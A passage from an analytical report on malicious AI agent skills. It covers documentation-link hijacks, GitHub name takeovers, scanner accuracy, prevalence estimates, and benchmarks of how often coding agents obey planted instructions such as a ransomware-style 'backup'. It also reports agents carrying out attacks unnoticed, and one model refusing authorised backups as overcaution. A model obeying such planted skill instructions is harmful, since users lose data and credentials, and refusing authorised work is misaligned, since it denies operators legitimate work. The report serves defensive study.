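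Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed the attack from the public skill file and its GitHub submission and review record. He found no malicious code and no instruction out of place in an honest guide to new software. The skill contained instructions to treat the online documentation as "the ground truth", install what was missing and avoid bothering the user with technical details, which are all reasonable if the documentation is genuine. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which contained the name Stitch but did not belong to Google.

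The file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its results. If AIR gives up the address, the next owner could write instructions for every agent that still uses the skill.

Independent evidence also shows that scanners approved the skill. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit on skills.sh dated 23 April, rated it safe. A second Gen Agent Trust Hub audit, also titled *brand-landingpage* (2026) and dated 2 May, gave the copy in the popular collection the same rating. Tessl's *brand-landingpage* page, on another site that lists skills, shows a pass from Snyk with no findings.

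The scanner in the April audit detected the skill's link, but it recorded the address as the vendor's own and described the installation as "a standard setup procedure". Comparing the address with Google's real one would have exposed the skill before AIR changed anything. News reports attributed AIR's success to scanners not examining the pages a skill links to, but part of the failure here was not checking who owned the website.

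AIR's claim that 26,000 agents ran the script could be right, but the public install count does not confirm it. In July, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) page showed 27,500 installs. If all the agents had come through skills.sh, about 95% of those installs would have had to run the script. Some people may have installed the skill directly from GitHub, which the skills.sh counter would miss.

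It is also unclear how much the popular collection's stars helped. An earlier copy of *brand-landingpage*, in a different account, had two stars and 64 installs a week, according to its skills.sh page. The copy in the popular collection did far better, but AIR also paid for advertising.

| AIR's claim | Evidence from outside AIR |
|---|---|
| A popular GitHub collection accepted the skill | GitHub's public records and the skills.sh listing |
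| The skill sent agents to an address that was not Google's | The public skill file |
| Every scanner AIR tried approved the skill | Audit records for some scanners, but not for Cisco's or NVIDIA's |
| AIR replaced the page and agents ran its script | None |
| The script reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts | None; the install count is similar but measures something else |
| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | None |

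AIR has a commercial reason to make the danger look large. CTech reports that the company, founded in February 2026, has raised $50 million to develop a security platform for AI agents. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* notes that AIR's account of the test ends by promoting the company's managed marketplace for skills.

The method does not depend on AIR's numbers, though, because whoever owns a web page can change it, as money-radar's publisher could with its product list. Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside content for this reason. According to SiliconANGLE, AIR also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons that took instructions from unverified outside sources, with 6.7 million installations in total. These figures are also self-reported, and they cover add-ons other than skills. Most of these sources are presumably harmless,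 so a repository that banned all outside instructions would block many honest publishers.

### Skills that a stranger could take over

A stranger could have taken over seven projects by registering the old names of renamed GitHub accounts, according to *Context Matters*. Together, these projects held 121 skills listed on public sites. The paper reports no real attack of this kind.

To test each project, the researchers registered the abandoned account name and entered the old project name on GitHub's form for new projects, which showed whether GitHub would let them create it. They did not create it, because that would have broken the redirect to the original project's new address.

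Of the 121 skills, 77 were on skills.sh and 44 on another site, SkillsDirectory. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, although one had 2,032. The true number of exposed skills was probably higher, because the researchers had to register accounts by hand and so tested only projects with at least five stars. Most abandoned projects are likely to have fewer.

This affects only a small share of the tens of thousands of skills on skills.sh. But users would find a takeover hard to notice, because the listing could keep its name and the install count from its previous owner. The researchers also found 21,800 listed skills that no longer existed in their source projects. Most of these could not be taken over, but they show that people rarely checked listings against their sources.

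### Would pinned versions or repeated scans help?

The Hacker News recommends both pinning skills and scanning them repeatedly, which protect against different changes. Pinning a skill means installing one exact version and refusing any other until somebody approves the change. Repeated scanning checks the skill again after publication, on a schedule or whenever its files change.

| Change after the first check | Pinned version | Repeated scans |
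|---|---|---|
| The owner updates the skill's files | Keeps the version that passed | Can catch the change after a delay |
| Someone rewrites an outside page | No protection | Can help only if the scanner also reads the page |
| A stranger takes over the source project | Blocks new files if the pin identifies the exact contents | Can catch harmful files after a delay |

Pinning is the stronger defence against updates, but it preserves whatever the user has installed, so its value depends on how well the user checked the files first. Someone who had checked and pinned the Paperclip skills on 8 July would have kept the clean files when the attacker added the malicious setup guide, but someone who pinned them on 12 July would have kept the guide.

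Pinning a skill also blocks repairs, so a vulnerable skill stays vulnerable until somebody reviews the new version and moves the pin. A company may have staff for this, but most individual users will either approve every update without reading it or never update at all.

Some types of pin protect against a takeover better than others. Git, the system behind GitHub, gives each saved version of a project an identifier calculated from its contents. If a stranger recreates the project with different files, they will not match the old identifier, and an installation pinned to it should fail. A pin to an ordinary version number is weaker, because the new owner can give the same number to different files. Repositories can also avoid the problem by storing their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does and as *Context Matters* recommends to the other sites.

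Repeated scans are better at protecting people who have not installed the skill yet. They always leave some delay, but a daily scan could have cut the time that the Paperclip skills were malicious from three weeks to about a day, provided the scanner recognised the instructions.

Cost should not prevent a repository from scanning its skills regularly. *Context Matters* tested a method that uses a language model to compare a skill with the rest of its GitHub project. The method cost about one cent per skill, or a fifth of a cent when the system could reuse earlier work. At those prices, one scan of the 86,800 skills on skills.sh in March 2026 would have cost roughly $180 to $840.

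However, that method might have missed the Paperclip attack. It looks for skills that do not fit the project around them, and these skills fit because the attacker had copied the whole project. It also reads only part of each project to save money, so it could have skipped the setup guide. The researchers warn that a capable attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

Neither pinning nor scanning a skill works well when someone rewrites a page it links to. If a user had pinned brand-landingpage from the first day and scanned it every hour, its files would have looked the same each time. A scanner could also visit the linked page, but the page's owner could show the scanner a harmless version or change the text only briefly. It is safer to put the documentation in the skill's folder, where a pin would cover it. The documentation would then go out of date, which is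 a drawback for new software like Stitch.

An organisation can also decide which skills its staff may install. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) says private channels could plausibly keep malicious skills out by controlling where skills come from and who approves them. If such a channel stores its own copies, it handles updates and takeovers much as pinning does. Reviewers would also have to reject any skill that takes its instructions from a page they don't control, even if the page is harmless when they read it.

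## How many public skills are malicious, and how many people installed them?

Researchers who scanned large collections of skills and checked the results by hand usually found that one to three skills per thousand were malicious. Published figures run as high as 46.8%, but most of the high ones count scanner warnings or careless code, not attacks. ClawHub was a real exception in early February 2026, when about 12% of its skills were malicious by Koi's count.

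Nobody knows how many people these skills harmed. Repositories publish install counts, but an attacker can inflate them, and an install doesn't show that an attack worked.

### The large scans

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that 26.1% of skills had at least one vulnerability. Four of the same researchers also worked on *Do Not Mention This to the User*, which confirmed 157 malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study for the security company Snyk, searched ClawHub's history. ESET ran the largest scan, described in Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026).

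| Scan | Skills collected | Repositories | Sample | What it counts | How the team confirmed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | December 2025 | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 31,132 | Malice, carelessness and risky patterns | Automated detector, tested on labelled skills | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 98,380 | Malicious skills | Test runs, then two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
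| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | To 3 February 2026 | ClawHub | 3,984 | Critical security issues | Automated detector | 534 (13.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | To 3 February 2026 | ClawHub | 3,984 | Malicious payloads | Manual review of some flagged skills | 76 (1.9%) |
| Bitdefender | Early February 2026 | ClawHub | – | Malicious skills | The company's own analysis | About 17% |
| Wang and colleagues | About March 2026 | Seven, including ClawHub and skills.sh | 150,108 | Malicious skills | Two reviewers, with a third for disagreements | 400 of 620 flagged (0.27%) |
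| ESET, in Help Net Security | To May 2026 | Several public repositories | Almost 900,000 | Malicious skills | The company's own analysis | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |
| Etteib and colleagues | 2026 | LobeHub, ClawHub, skills.sh | 134,934 | Malicious skills | Two reviewers | 131 (0.10%), of which 82 hidden (0.06%) |

Nobody outside these teams has fully checked their counts. Snyk, Bitdefender and ESET sell security products and classified the skills themselves. The academic teams also judged their own detectors' results, although two people reviewed each skill separately. Liu and colleagues' count has the most outside support, because the repositories' operators eventually removed all 157 skills that the team reported. But this is weak confirmation, because an operator loses almost nothing by removing a reported skill.

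VirusTotal's figure of 35,878, from Part III of its series *From Automation to Infection*, is the number of skills it analysed, not the number that were malicious. Somebody had submitted each skill for analysis, so they are not a random sample of any repository.

### Vulnerable skills are much more common than malicious ones

*Agent Skills in the Wild* and the study of 157 malicious skills cover the same two repositories, a month apart. The share of skills that the first found vulnerable is more than 150 times the share that the second found malicious. The repositories grew a great deal in that month, but growth can't explain a difference this large.

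The estimates differ mostly because they use different definitions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* counts a skill as vulnerable if it matches any of 14 patterns. Some of these suggest deliberate theft, while others are poor habits, such as asking for more access than a task needs or installing another program without specifying which version. The paper states that its method can't reliably separate malice from negligence.

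They also report that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent", which is still over 30 times the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. This is probably because the authors gave each pattern a severity in advance, whatever the skill was for. For example, collecting credentials counts as high severity, but a skill that connects to a paid service may need to read the user's key. Skills for security testing had the highest rate of vulnerabilities, at 67.4%, but the authors accept that this figure includes the tools' normal functions as well as flaws.

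In Snyk's study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills and found 1,467 with a security issue of some kind. Snyk's blog post on the study, which *Context Matters* cites, mislabeled the larger number in its headline as "1467 Malicious Payloads". Wang and colleagues then repeated it in their paper as a count of malicious payloads on ClawHub. The same headline gives the share of skills with prompt injection as 36%, but the technical report gives 2.6% for ClawHub.

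The count of 76 is too low, because the team did not have time to review every skill its detectors had flagged. Koi counted 341 malicious skills on the same site in the same few days. Snyk's 13.4% for critical issues is close to Koi's 12%, and Bitdefender's 17% is a little higher. These percentages are more believable as rough estimates of malware than the 26.1%, because they describe ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, when attackers were uploading hundreds of skills.

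### How often scanners disagree

Many of the highest figures come from the scanners that repositories run on their own skills. *Context Matters* collected these scanners' results in March 2026 and found that they had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh, and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

These rates can't show which repository is most dangerous, because each repository uses different scanners. ClawHub used VirusTotal and a language model, skills.sh used three outside companies, and SkillsDirectory used more than 50 fixed rules. When the researchers ran Cisco's scanner on skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, it flagged 16.7% and 14.0%, which removed most of the gap between the two. Their own language-model check flagged more, 38.8% on ClawHub and 27.3% on skills.sh.

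The scanners also flagged different skills. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh:

| Number of scanners that flagged a skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

Nearly a third of the skills received at least one warning, but in most of those cases the other four scanners disagreed. The share is higher when counted by project. On skills.sh, 46% of the GitHub projects contained at least one flagged skill, as did 51% of the projects with more than 1,000 stars. It is very unlikely that half of the popular projects contain malware. A project with many skills has more chances to set off a false alarm.

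### Why a good scanner can be wrong most of the time

When malicious skills are rare, even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a repository has 100,000 skills, of which 0.2% are malicious. Its scanner detects 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, rates similar to those of the better detectors in laboratory tests.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
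|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 4,990 | 5,170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 94,810 | 94,830 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Only 180 of the 5,170 warnings (3.5%) are correct. If the repository's operators counted every flagged skill as malicious, they would report a rate of 5.2%, 26 times the true rate.

If *p* is the malicious share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that are correct is:

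*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The result depends heavily on *p*. If 12% of a repository's skills were malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub in February, 71% of the same scanner's warnings would be correct.

Liu and colleagues used an automated search that flagged 4,287 skills, and they confirmed 157 of those (3.7%) as malicious.

Estimating the share of malicious skills from a scanner's flag rate is unreliable because a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the result greatly. Suppose a scanner with the same 90% detection rate flags 6% of the skills in a repository. About 1.2% of the skills are malicious if its false-alarm rate is 5%, but none are if that rate is 6%. Researchers rarely know a scanner's false-alarm rate on real skills to within one percentage point, so they have to review the flagged skills to learn how many are malicious.

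### What remained after checking the surrounding projects

*Context Matters* tried to remove false alarms by comparing flagged skills with the GitHub projects that contained them. For example, a skill that handles passwords is less suspicious inside a well-documented password manager. The study drew a random sample of 3,000 skills that both Cisco's scanner and its own language-model check rated high-risk, and was able to examine 2,887 of them. Only 15 of those, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

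The paper's abstract says that "only 0.52% remain suspicious". This is a share of the skills that two scanners had already flagged, not of the collection of 238,180 skills mentioned shortly before it. The figure also leaves out ClawHub, because ClawHub's skills have no GitHub project to compare them with.

The true number in the sample may be higher than 15. Those 15 skills matched their projects, but the projects looked suspicious and were not security tools. The researchers do not seem to have counted as suspicious another 121 skills that scored poorly because they had little connection to their projects or the projects were immature.

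Two reviewers checked the method by inspecting 18 projects from the flagged group and judged all 18 harmless. This agrees with the study's conclusion, but the sample is very small. Even if 15% of the flagged projects were malicious, a random sample of 18 would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of them. The study gives good evidence that most scanner warnings are false alarms, but not a reliable estimate of how many skills are malicious.

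### What the confirmed counts miss

Confirmed counts can miss malicious skills, because reviewers see only the skills that a detector has flagged. Liu and colleagues never reviewed the 94,093 skills that their first search did not flag. They ran each of the 4,287 suspicious ones for at most 60 seconds, so they could have missed an attack that started later.

To estimate how many attacks they had missed, the team reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious. Of these, 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to work. If the same rate applies to all 4,130, the team missed about 78 malicious skills, which would raise the malicious share from 0.16% to 0.24%.

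They also report that 93.2% of the 413 had "dormant triggers", meaning code that did not run during the test. If all that code were malicious, the true share would be about 4%. This seems unlikely, because the researchers categorized these skills separately from missed attacks, and harmless programs also contain code that runs only in certain situations. But they don't say how many triggers they considered dangerous, which leaves a large uncertainty in the most carefully tested of these studies.

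The figure from Etteib and colleagues would nearly double, to 0.19%, if it included all 121 skills that their reviewers disagreed about. Of the 131 skills they confirmed as malicious, 49 were openly so, with words such as "stealer" in the title. The researchers suspect that people published these for testing. That leaves 82 whose malicious purpose was hidden. The team looked mainly for harmful instructions, so it would have missed many attacks that were only in scripts.

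Even with these gaps, a share above 1% across many repositories would be surprising. The true share in Wang and colleagues' collection could reach 1% only if their detector had missed almost three-quarters of the malicious skills, but it missed 8% of the known attacks in its laboratory test.

### Copies, dates and removals

The share of malicious skills also varies by repository. Wang and colleagues used the same detector and reviewers for all seven repositories they studied, so their results allow a fairer comparison than the repositories' own scanner warnings do. The table shows samples before the researchers removed duplicates.

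| Repository | Skills | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 37,858 | 230 | 0.61% |
| skills.rest | 9,643 | 58 | 0.60% |
| SkillsMP | 11,064 | 35 | 0.32% |
| Smithery | 10,598 | 20 | 0.19% |
| SkillsLLM | 30,734 | 25 | 0.08% |
| Skills Directory | 34,092 | 25 | 0.07% |
| skills.sh | 30,789 | 7 | 0.02% |

ClawHub's rate was about 27 times that of skills.sh but far below the 12% that Koi had found there a month or two earlier. Part of the drop must be due to the tens of thousands of other skills ClawHub had since gained. Removals and differences in method could explain the rest. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 of 30,228 ClawHub skills as malicious, an even smaller share.

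According to Help Net Security, the number of skills that ESET had judged malicious rose from about 600 in March to over 3,000 in May. ESET's collection grew faster, from 60,000 skills to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%. This does not prove that public skills became safer, because ESET may have started with the riskier repositories.

ESET's count may also include skills that don't endanger the person who installs them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that some of the tools are offered to attackers for use against others. Intent is also sometimes unclear. The "debugging helpers", for example, looked to ESET partly like a laboratory test but also stole login keys.

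Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports a November count by the security company Acronis. The count is higher than Koi's 341, but without knowing how many skills Acronis examined, we can't tell whether malicious skills had become more common.

Removed skills can raise or lower a study's figure, depending on whether the study counts them. *Agent Skills in the Wild* excluded 7,353 skills, 17% of those first collected, because their source projects no longer existed. It warns that malicious skills were probably more common among the deleted ones. Snyk used a historical copy of ClawHub, which included skills that users could no longer install. A scan of current listings is better for judging what a user might install today than an archive, which is more useful for measuring how much attackers have published.

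Attackers often publish the same skill many times, which also affects the counts. Snyk's team counted each copy under a new name or account separately. That makes sense for measuring how likely a user is to come across a malicious skill, but it overstates the number of different attacks. In the study of 157 malicious skills, 85 came from a single publisher. Without that publisher, the malicious share would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%.

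### Data Thieves, Agent Hijackers and one busy publisher

Liu and colleagues divide most of their 157 malicious skills into two types. Data Thieves download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials and send them away. Agent Hijackers try to override the agent's instructions, as the email skill with the secret blind copies did.

| Type | Runs outside code | Overrides the agent's instructions | Skills |
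|---|---|---|---|
| Data Thieves | Yes | No | 110 |
| Agent Hijackers | No | Yes | 16 |
| Hybrids | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Neither | No | No | 23 |

The researchers argue that repositories need different defences against each type. A tool that monitors running code can catch a Data Thief, but it may miss an Agent Hijacker whose instructions only change how the agent uses its normal tools. To find those, a scanner has to analyse what the instructions mean. Disguised code appeared in 13 of the Data Thieves and none of the Agent Hijackers.

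Some skills don't fit either description. Plan Refine, for example, sent the agent's requests to Claude through an outside server and substituted a different model. Whoever ran the server could read the user's prompts, code and documents.

The publisher who imitated 85 brands accounts for 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%), which strongly affects the overall figures. The brands came from 15 industries, including finance and healthcare. The researchers found both credential collection and outside code in 83 of that publisher's skills, but in only 5 of the other 72.

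At least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves must therefore have come from this one publisher. Without this publisher's 85 skills, there would be 25 to 35 Data Thieves and 14 to 16 Agent Hijackers, or about two to one instead of seven to one. The researchers also count each of the 85 skills as separate evidence that attackers specialise in one type or the other. One attacker made them all from the same template, so the evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks.

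Other studies support the finding that theft is the most common aim. Wang and colleagues classified 359 of their 400 malicious skills as data theft and 26 as attempts to override or deceive the agent. Of the 82 hidden malicious skills Etteib and colleagues found, 35 stole credentials and 34 installed malware.

Each of the publisher's skills contained the same 26 lines, so they would have been easy to remove together. A repository that compared new skills with each other could have found more than half of the 157. But the number of skills from one publisher doesn't measure how many people installed them.

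### What install counts can show

Jamieson O'Reilly's demonstration skill on ClawHub shows that a download count is weak evidence of how many people installed a skill. Its counter combined downloads he had faked with those of real users, and visitors to the page couldn't tell them apart, so the total was not a count of victims. The inflated count also helped attract real users, so a high number can be a reason for concern even when it is wrong. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, OpenClaw later brought in O'Reilly, the founder of the security company Dvuln, as a senior security consultant.

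Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn against treating popularity as a sign of safety, because they saw many malicious skills reach high download counts before ClawHub removed them. They found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh in early February, which suggests that popular skills were safer there at the time. But popularity was not a reliable sign of safety when an attacker copied Paperclip's skills later that year. The install counters for those copies eventually totaled 1.7 million.

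Even an accurate download count measures only one of the steps that lead to harm, and the number of victims depends heavily on the later steps. Suppose a malicious skill has 10,000 downloads. Before anyone loses data, the agent must open the skill, the model or the user must follow the harmful instruction, the payload must work on that computer, and it must find something worth stealing. If half get through each step, there are 625 victims. If 80% do, there are about 4,100. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for any of the campaigns on ClawHub or skills.sh.

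Install counts can also be too low. The count on skills.sh doesn't include people who turn off usage reporting or copy the skill's folder directly from GitHub. If the same malicious skill appears in several repositories, each count covers only some of its installs.

Installs are very unevenly spread. Of the 62,219 skills on skills.sh for which *Context Matters* had scanner results, only 755 had more than 1,000 installs. The share of malicious skills in a repository is a poor guide to the share of users at risk, because one widely installed malicious skill does more harm than hundreds that nobody installs.

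A record of when the payload ran would be better evidence than an install count. AIR's script produced such a record in the test with brand-landingpage, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the result. Antivirus companies may know how often their software has blocked a skill's payload on customers' computers, and publishing those numbers would show more about the harm than another count of malicious skills.

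## Do coding agents and assistants follow malicious skills in tests?

After someone installs a malicious skill, whether they lose data often depends on the agent following the harmful instruction. In controlled tests, commercial agents often followed it. Published rates range from under 10% to about 96%, depending on the model, how well the attacker disguised the instruction and what the researchers counted as a success. All these rates come from models released before July 2026.

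### Backups and ransomware in Skill-Inject

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) planted harmful instructions in 23 skills and gave agents ordinary tasks that called for those skills, such as editing a presentation. It paired 71 instructions with different tasks to make 202 test cases, and ran each one in an isolated container. A language model then examined the agent's answer, the files and a record of every command to judge whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the attack. Three of the four authors are academics in Tübingen, and the fourth works for Snyk.

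Thirty of the instructions were plainly harmful ones that no agent should ever carry out. One was disguised as a data-security rule in a skill for Python projects. An agent that obeyed it would perform a ransomware attack without any malware, by making password-protected copies of the user's documents, sending the password to the attacker and deleting the originals.

The other 41 depended on context. For example, a PowerPoint skill contained an instruction to back up every edited presentation to a central server. A company might well want this, and the agent can't tell from the skill whether the server belongs to the company or to an attacker.

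To make clear whether the backups were allowed, the researchers added a policy to the agent's standing instructions in some runs. One version authorised the backups and another forbade transfers to unapproved destinations. An agent that uploads the file despite the ban has clearly failed. Without a policy, it is harder to say what the agent should do, though it could at least ask the user.

The table shows how often each model carried out the planted instructions. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and Google's in Gemini CLI, a similar coding agent. A high figure in the last column is good, because the policy allowed the action.

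| Model | Plainly harmful | Context-dependent, no policy | Context-dependent, forbidden | Context-dependent, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
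| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |

Two of the models carried out more than 60% of the plainly harmful instructions, which should have been easy to refuse. GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's version of GPT-5.2 for programming, followed more than twice as many of them as GPT-5.2 did.

Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rates, but it completed only 65% of the users' own tasks with no policy, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Some of its apparent caution may be a failure to follow long instructions of any kind.

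Forbidding the action helped some models far more than others. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 30% to 7%, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly moved.

Under the opposite policy, in which the administrator authorised the action, Opus 4.5 almost never went ahead, and in one run it called the authorisation itself a prompt injection. The researchers count this as a loss of usefulness, but their policy ended with an order to comply, in capital letters, which might have made a careful person suspicious too. They tried other headings and endings without much success.

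The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper's text and tables differ. For context-dependent instructions without a policy, the text reports rates of 41% for Haiku 4.5 and 79% for Gemini 3 Flash, while the detailed results list 8.6% and 67.6%. Haiku is lowest and Gemini 3 Flash highest in both, so the order of the models is probably more reliable than the rates.

### How attackers could raise the rates

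Moving the harmful part of a skill from a single sentence in SKILL.md into a script raised the success rate from 54% to 72% for context-dependent attacks and from 54% to 63% for plainly harmful ones. In many cases the agent ran the script without checking it.

Adding a sentence to the skill's description also made attacks more successful. It raised the average success rate across three models and all the policies from 39% to 53%, and from 26% to 44% when a policy forbade the action. This may be because the agent already has the description in its system prompt when the user makes a request.

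An instruction's position in the file also mattered. Schmotz and colleagues placed each of 36 plainly harmful instructions at five different lines in the same file, and counted an attack as successful if any of the five worked. Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded for 67% of the instructions, compared with 46% in single runs on a larger set. The two sets differ, so the gap is approximate. A real attacker also gets many attempts, one for each user who installs the skill. If 10,000 agents opened a skill that worked 8.5% of the time, about 850 would carry out the attack.

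### Attacks that failed because the agent never used the file

*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and used a stricter measure of success. A program checked whether the harm had happened, for example whether private data had reached the attacker's address. The test contains 879 attacks in 71 skills.

In 687 of the attacks, the skill was harmful from the start. In the other 192, the first task seemed to go normally while a script altered the skill's files, and the harm came only when a later task used the altered skill. The table gives results for direct attacks, except in the last column. OpenCode is a coding agent that can use models from several companies.

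| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded when the agent used the poisoned file | Agent openly refused | Delayed attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 90.7% | 2.8% | 69.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 85.6% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 81.7% | 0.6% | 45.8% |
| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 68.4% | 5.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 62.6% | 25.3% | 51.6% |
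| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 62.9% | 3.2% | 42.4% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 62.0% | 20.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 41.3% | 37.8% | 9.4% |

Opus 4.7 did best by a wide margin and openly refused more often than any other model. But part of its lead seems to come from using the poisoned file less often. Dividing the first column by the second suggests it used the file in about 66% of runs, compared with 95% for GPT-5.4. If it had used the files as often as GPT-5.4 and still resisted them as well as it did, the attacks would have succeeded about 39% of the time.

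The same is true of the very low rate at which delayed attacks succeeded against Opus 4.7. Once the model engaged with the poisoned file, those attacks succeeded 41.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the direct ones. Ning and colleagues conclude that agents could become more vulnerable as they get better at using skills, unless their safeguards improve too. That seems right, since failing to read a skill is not a real safeguard.

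Delay also made the attacks harder to recognise. Sonnet 4.6 refused a quarter of the direct attacks but only 2% of the delayed ones, probably because nothing obviously bad happened during the first task.

Averaged across six of the agents, 30% of the runs with a direct attack completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so users would often have noticed nothing. The main exception was Opus 4.7, whose success on users' tasks fell from 61% to 48% when the skills were poisoned, most likely because an agent that rejects a suspicious skill also loses the skill's useful parts.

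These rates are for skills made by capable attackers rather than typical malicious skills. The researchers used Opus 4.7 to write the attacks and let it revise any that a detector flagged. For the direct attacks, they chose only files that agents had reached in at least 30% of normal runs. They also discarded 30% of the candidates as unworkable after trying them on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

A follow-up test added a general warning about malicious skills to the system prompt. Nearly every agent still carried out more than 70% of the attacks. The test used attacks chosen for their high success rates, so 70% is not a typical figure.

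### What Gemini CLI's 96% measures

The highest published rate of agents following malicious skills comes from Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They took 471 commands from a public library of security tests and had six language models write an innocent-sounding description of each. They then put the commands and descriptions into skill files, as a step the agent had to complete before any other work. Gemini CLI complied with 95.5% to 96.1% of the attacks, and Alibaba's Qwen Code with 71.6% to 74.0%. Which model had written the description made almost no difference.

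Several choices in the test design raised these rates. The user's request told the agent to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. The researchers approved every action automatically. They counted an attack as successful if the agent said it would run the command, whether or not the command then worked.

Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on the risk, because a real attacker could use a subtler disguise than a compulsory first step. That might work better, but users who have to approve commands would presumably stop some attacks, so the rates aren't necessarily a lower bound.

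The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than it appears from the narrow range. Three language models judged each run, and on Qwen's runs they agreed no more often than expected by chance. However, the final labels matched a separate human check well (kappa = 0.85).

In most of the study's failed attacks, the agents overlooked the malicious instruction or mentioned it without committing to run it. They explicitly recognised a danger in only 2% of all runs. In about 10% of the failed attacks on Qwen Code, the agent dismissed the instruction as irrelevant to the task, which Gemini CLI never did.

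Checking whether a step belongs to the task may be a better defence than checking whether it looks dangerous. An attacker can make almost any command sound safe, but would find it harder to explain why building a small web app requires sending files to an unknown recipient. Qwen Code followed 38.5% of the instructions to send data out, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI.

These rates are not comparable with those at which Guo and colleagues confirmed their generated attacks, because their system could learn from its failures and try again.

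### Why a skill is harder to resist than a web page

Suppose an agent is reading hotel reviews, and one contains an instruction to email the user's passport scan to the hotel. The user asked for information about hotels, so the agent has good reason to treat the instruction as part of a strange review. If the same instruction is in a hotel-booking skill, the agent has good reason to obey it, because the user installed the skill to tell it how to book hotels, and some hotels do ask for a passport.

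Older kinds of injection attack exploit a program's failure to keep commands separate from data. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that the skill format defines no such separation, so an attacker doesn't have to get around one.

Some of the better defences against prompt injection don't work for skills. Etteib and colleagues discuss one, called CaMeL, that divides the work between two models. One plans and acts but never reads untrusted text directly, and the other reads the text but can't act on it. This works for hotel reviews, but a skill is useful only if it can direct the model that acts.

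*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) compares attacks on web pages with malicious skill files, using the same models. It reports that handmade attacks on web pages failed in all 140 trials, while malicious skill files written for a coding agent succeeded in 33% of trials with Sonnet 4.6 and 67% with GPT-5.4.

Those averages cover only three of the study's 54 attack designs for Sonnet 4.6 and six for GPT-5.4. The coding agent received scripted replies to its commands instead of working on a real computer. The tasks also varied with the source of the text. Still, such a large gap is hard to explain by these differences alone.

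If an agent can't reject instructions just for being instructions, it has to judge which ones the user would have authorised, and that depends on facts outside the skill. Schmotz and colleagues give the example of an instruction to share a summary with the team, which is fine for internal documentation but leaks information if the agent is working on confidential files.

Current models are better at spotting suspicious text than at judging whether an instruction is authorised. Schmotz and colleagues asked seven models whether they would recommend a skill. Depending on the model, they recommended 88% to 99% of the clean skills and 4% to 35% of those with a planted instruction. When a policy authorised the planted action, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 recommended none of the skills. An agent that behaved this way would refuse to make a company's real backups as well as false ones.

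### What one approval covers

Two demonstrations from late 2025 show how an attack can get past a user who approves an agent's actions. Both used altered copies of skills that Anthropic had published.

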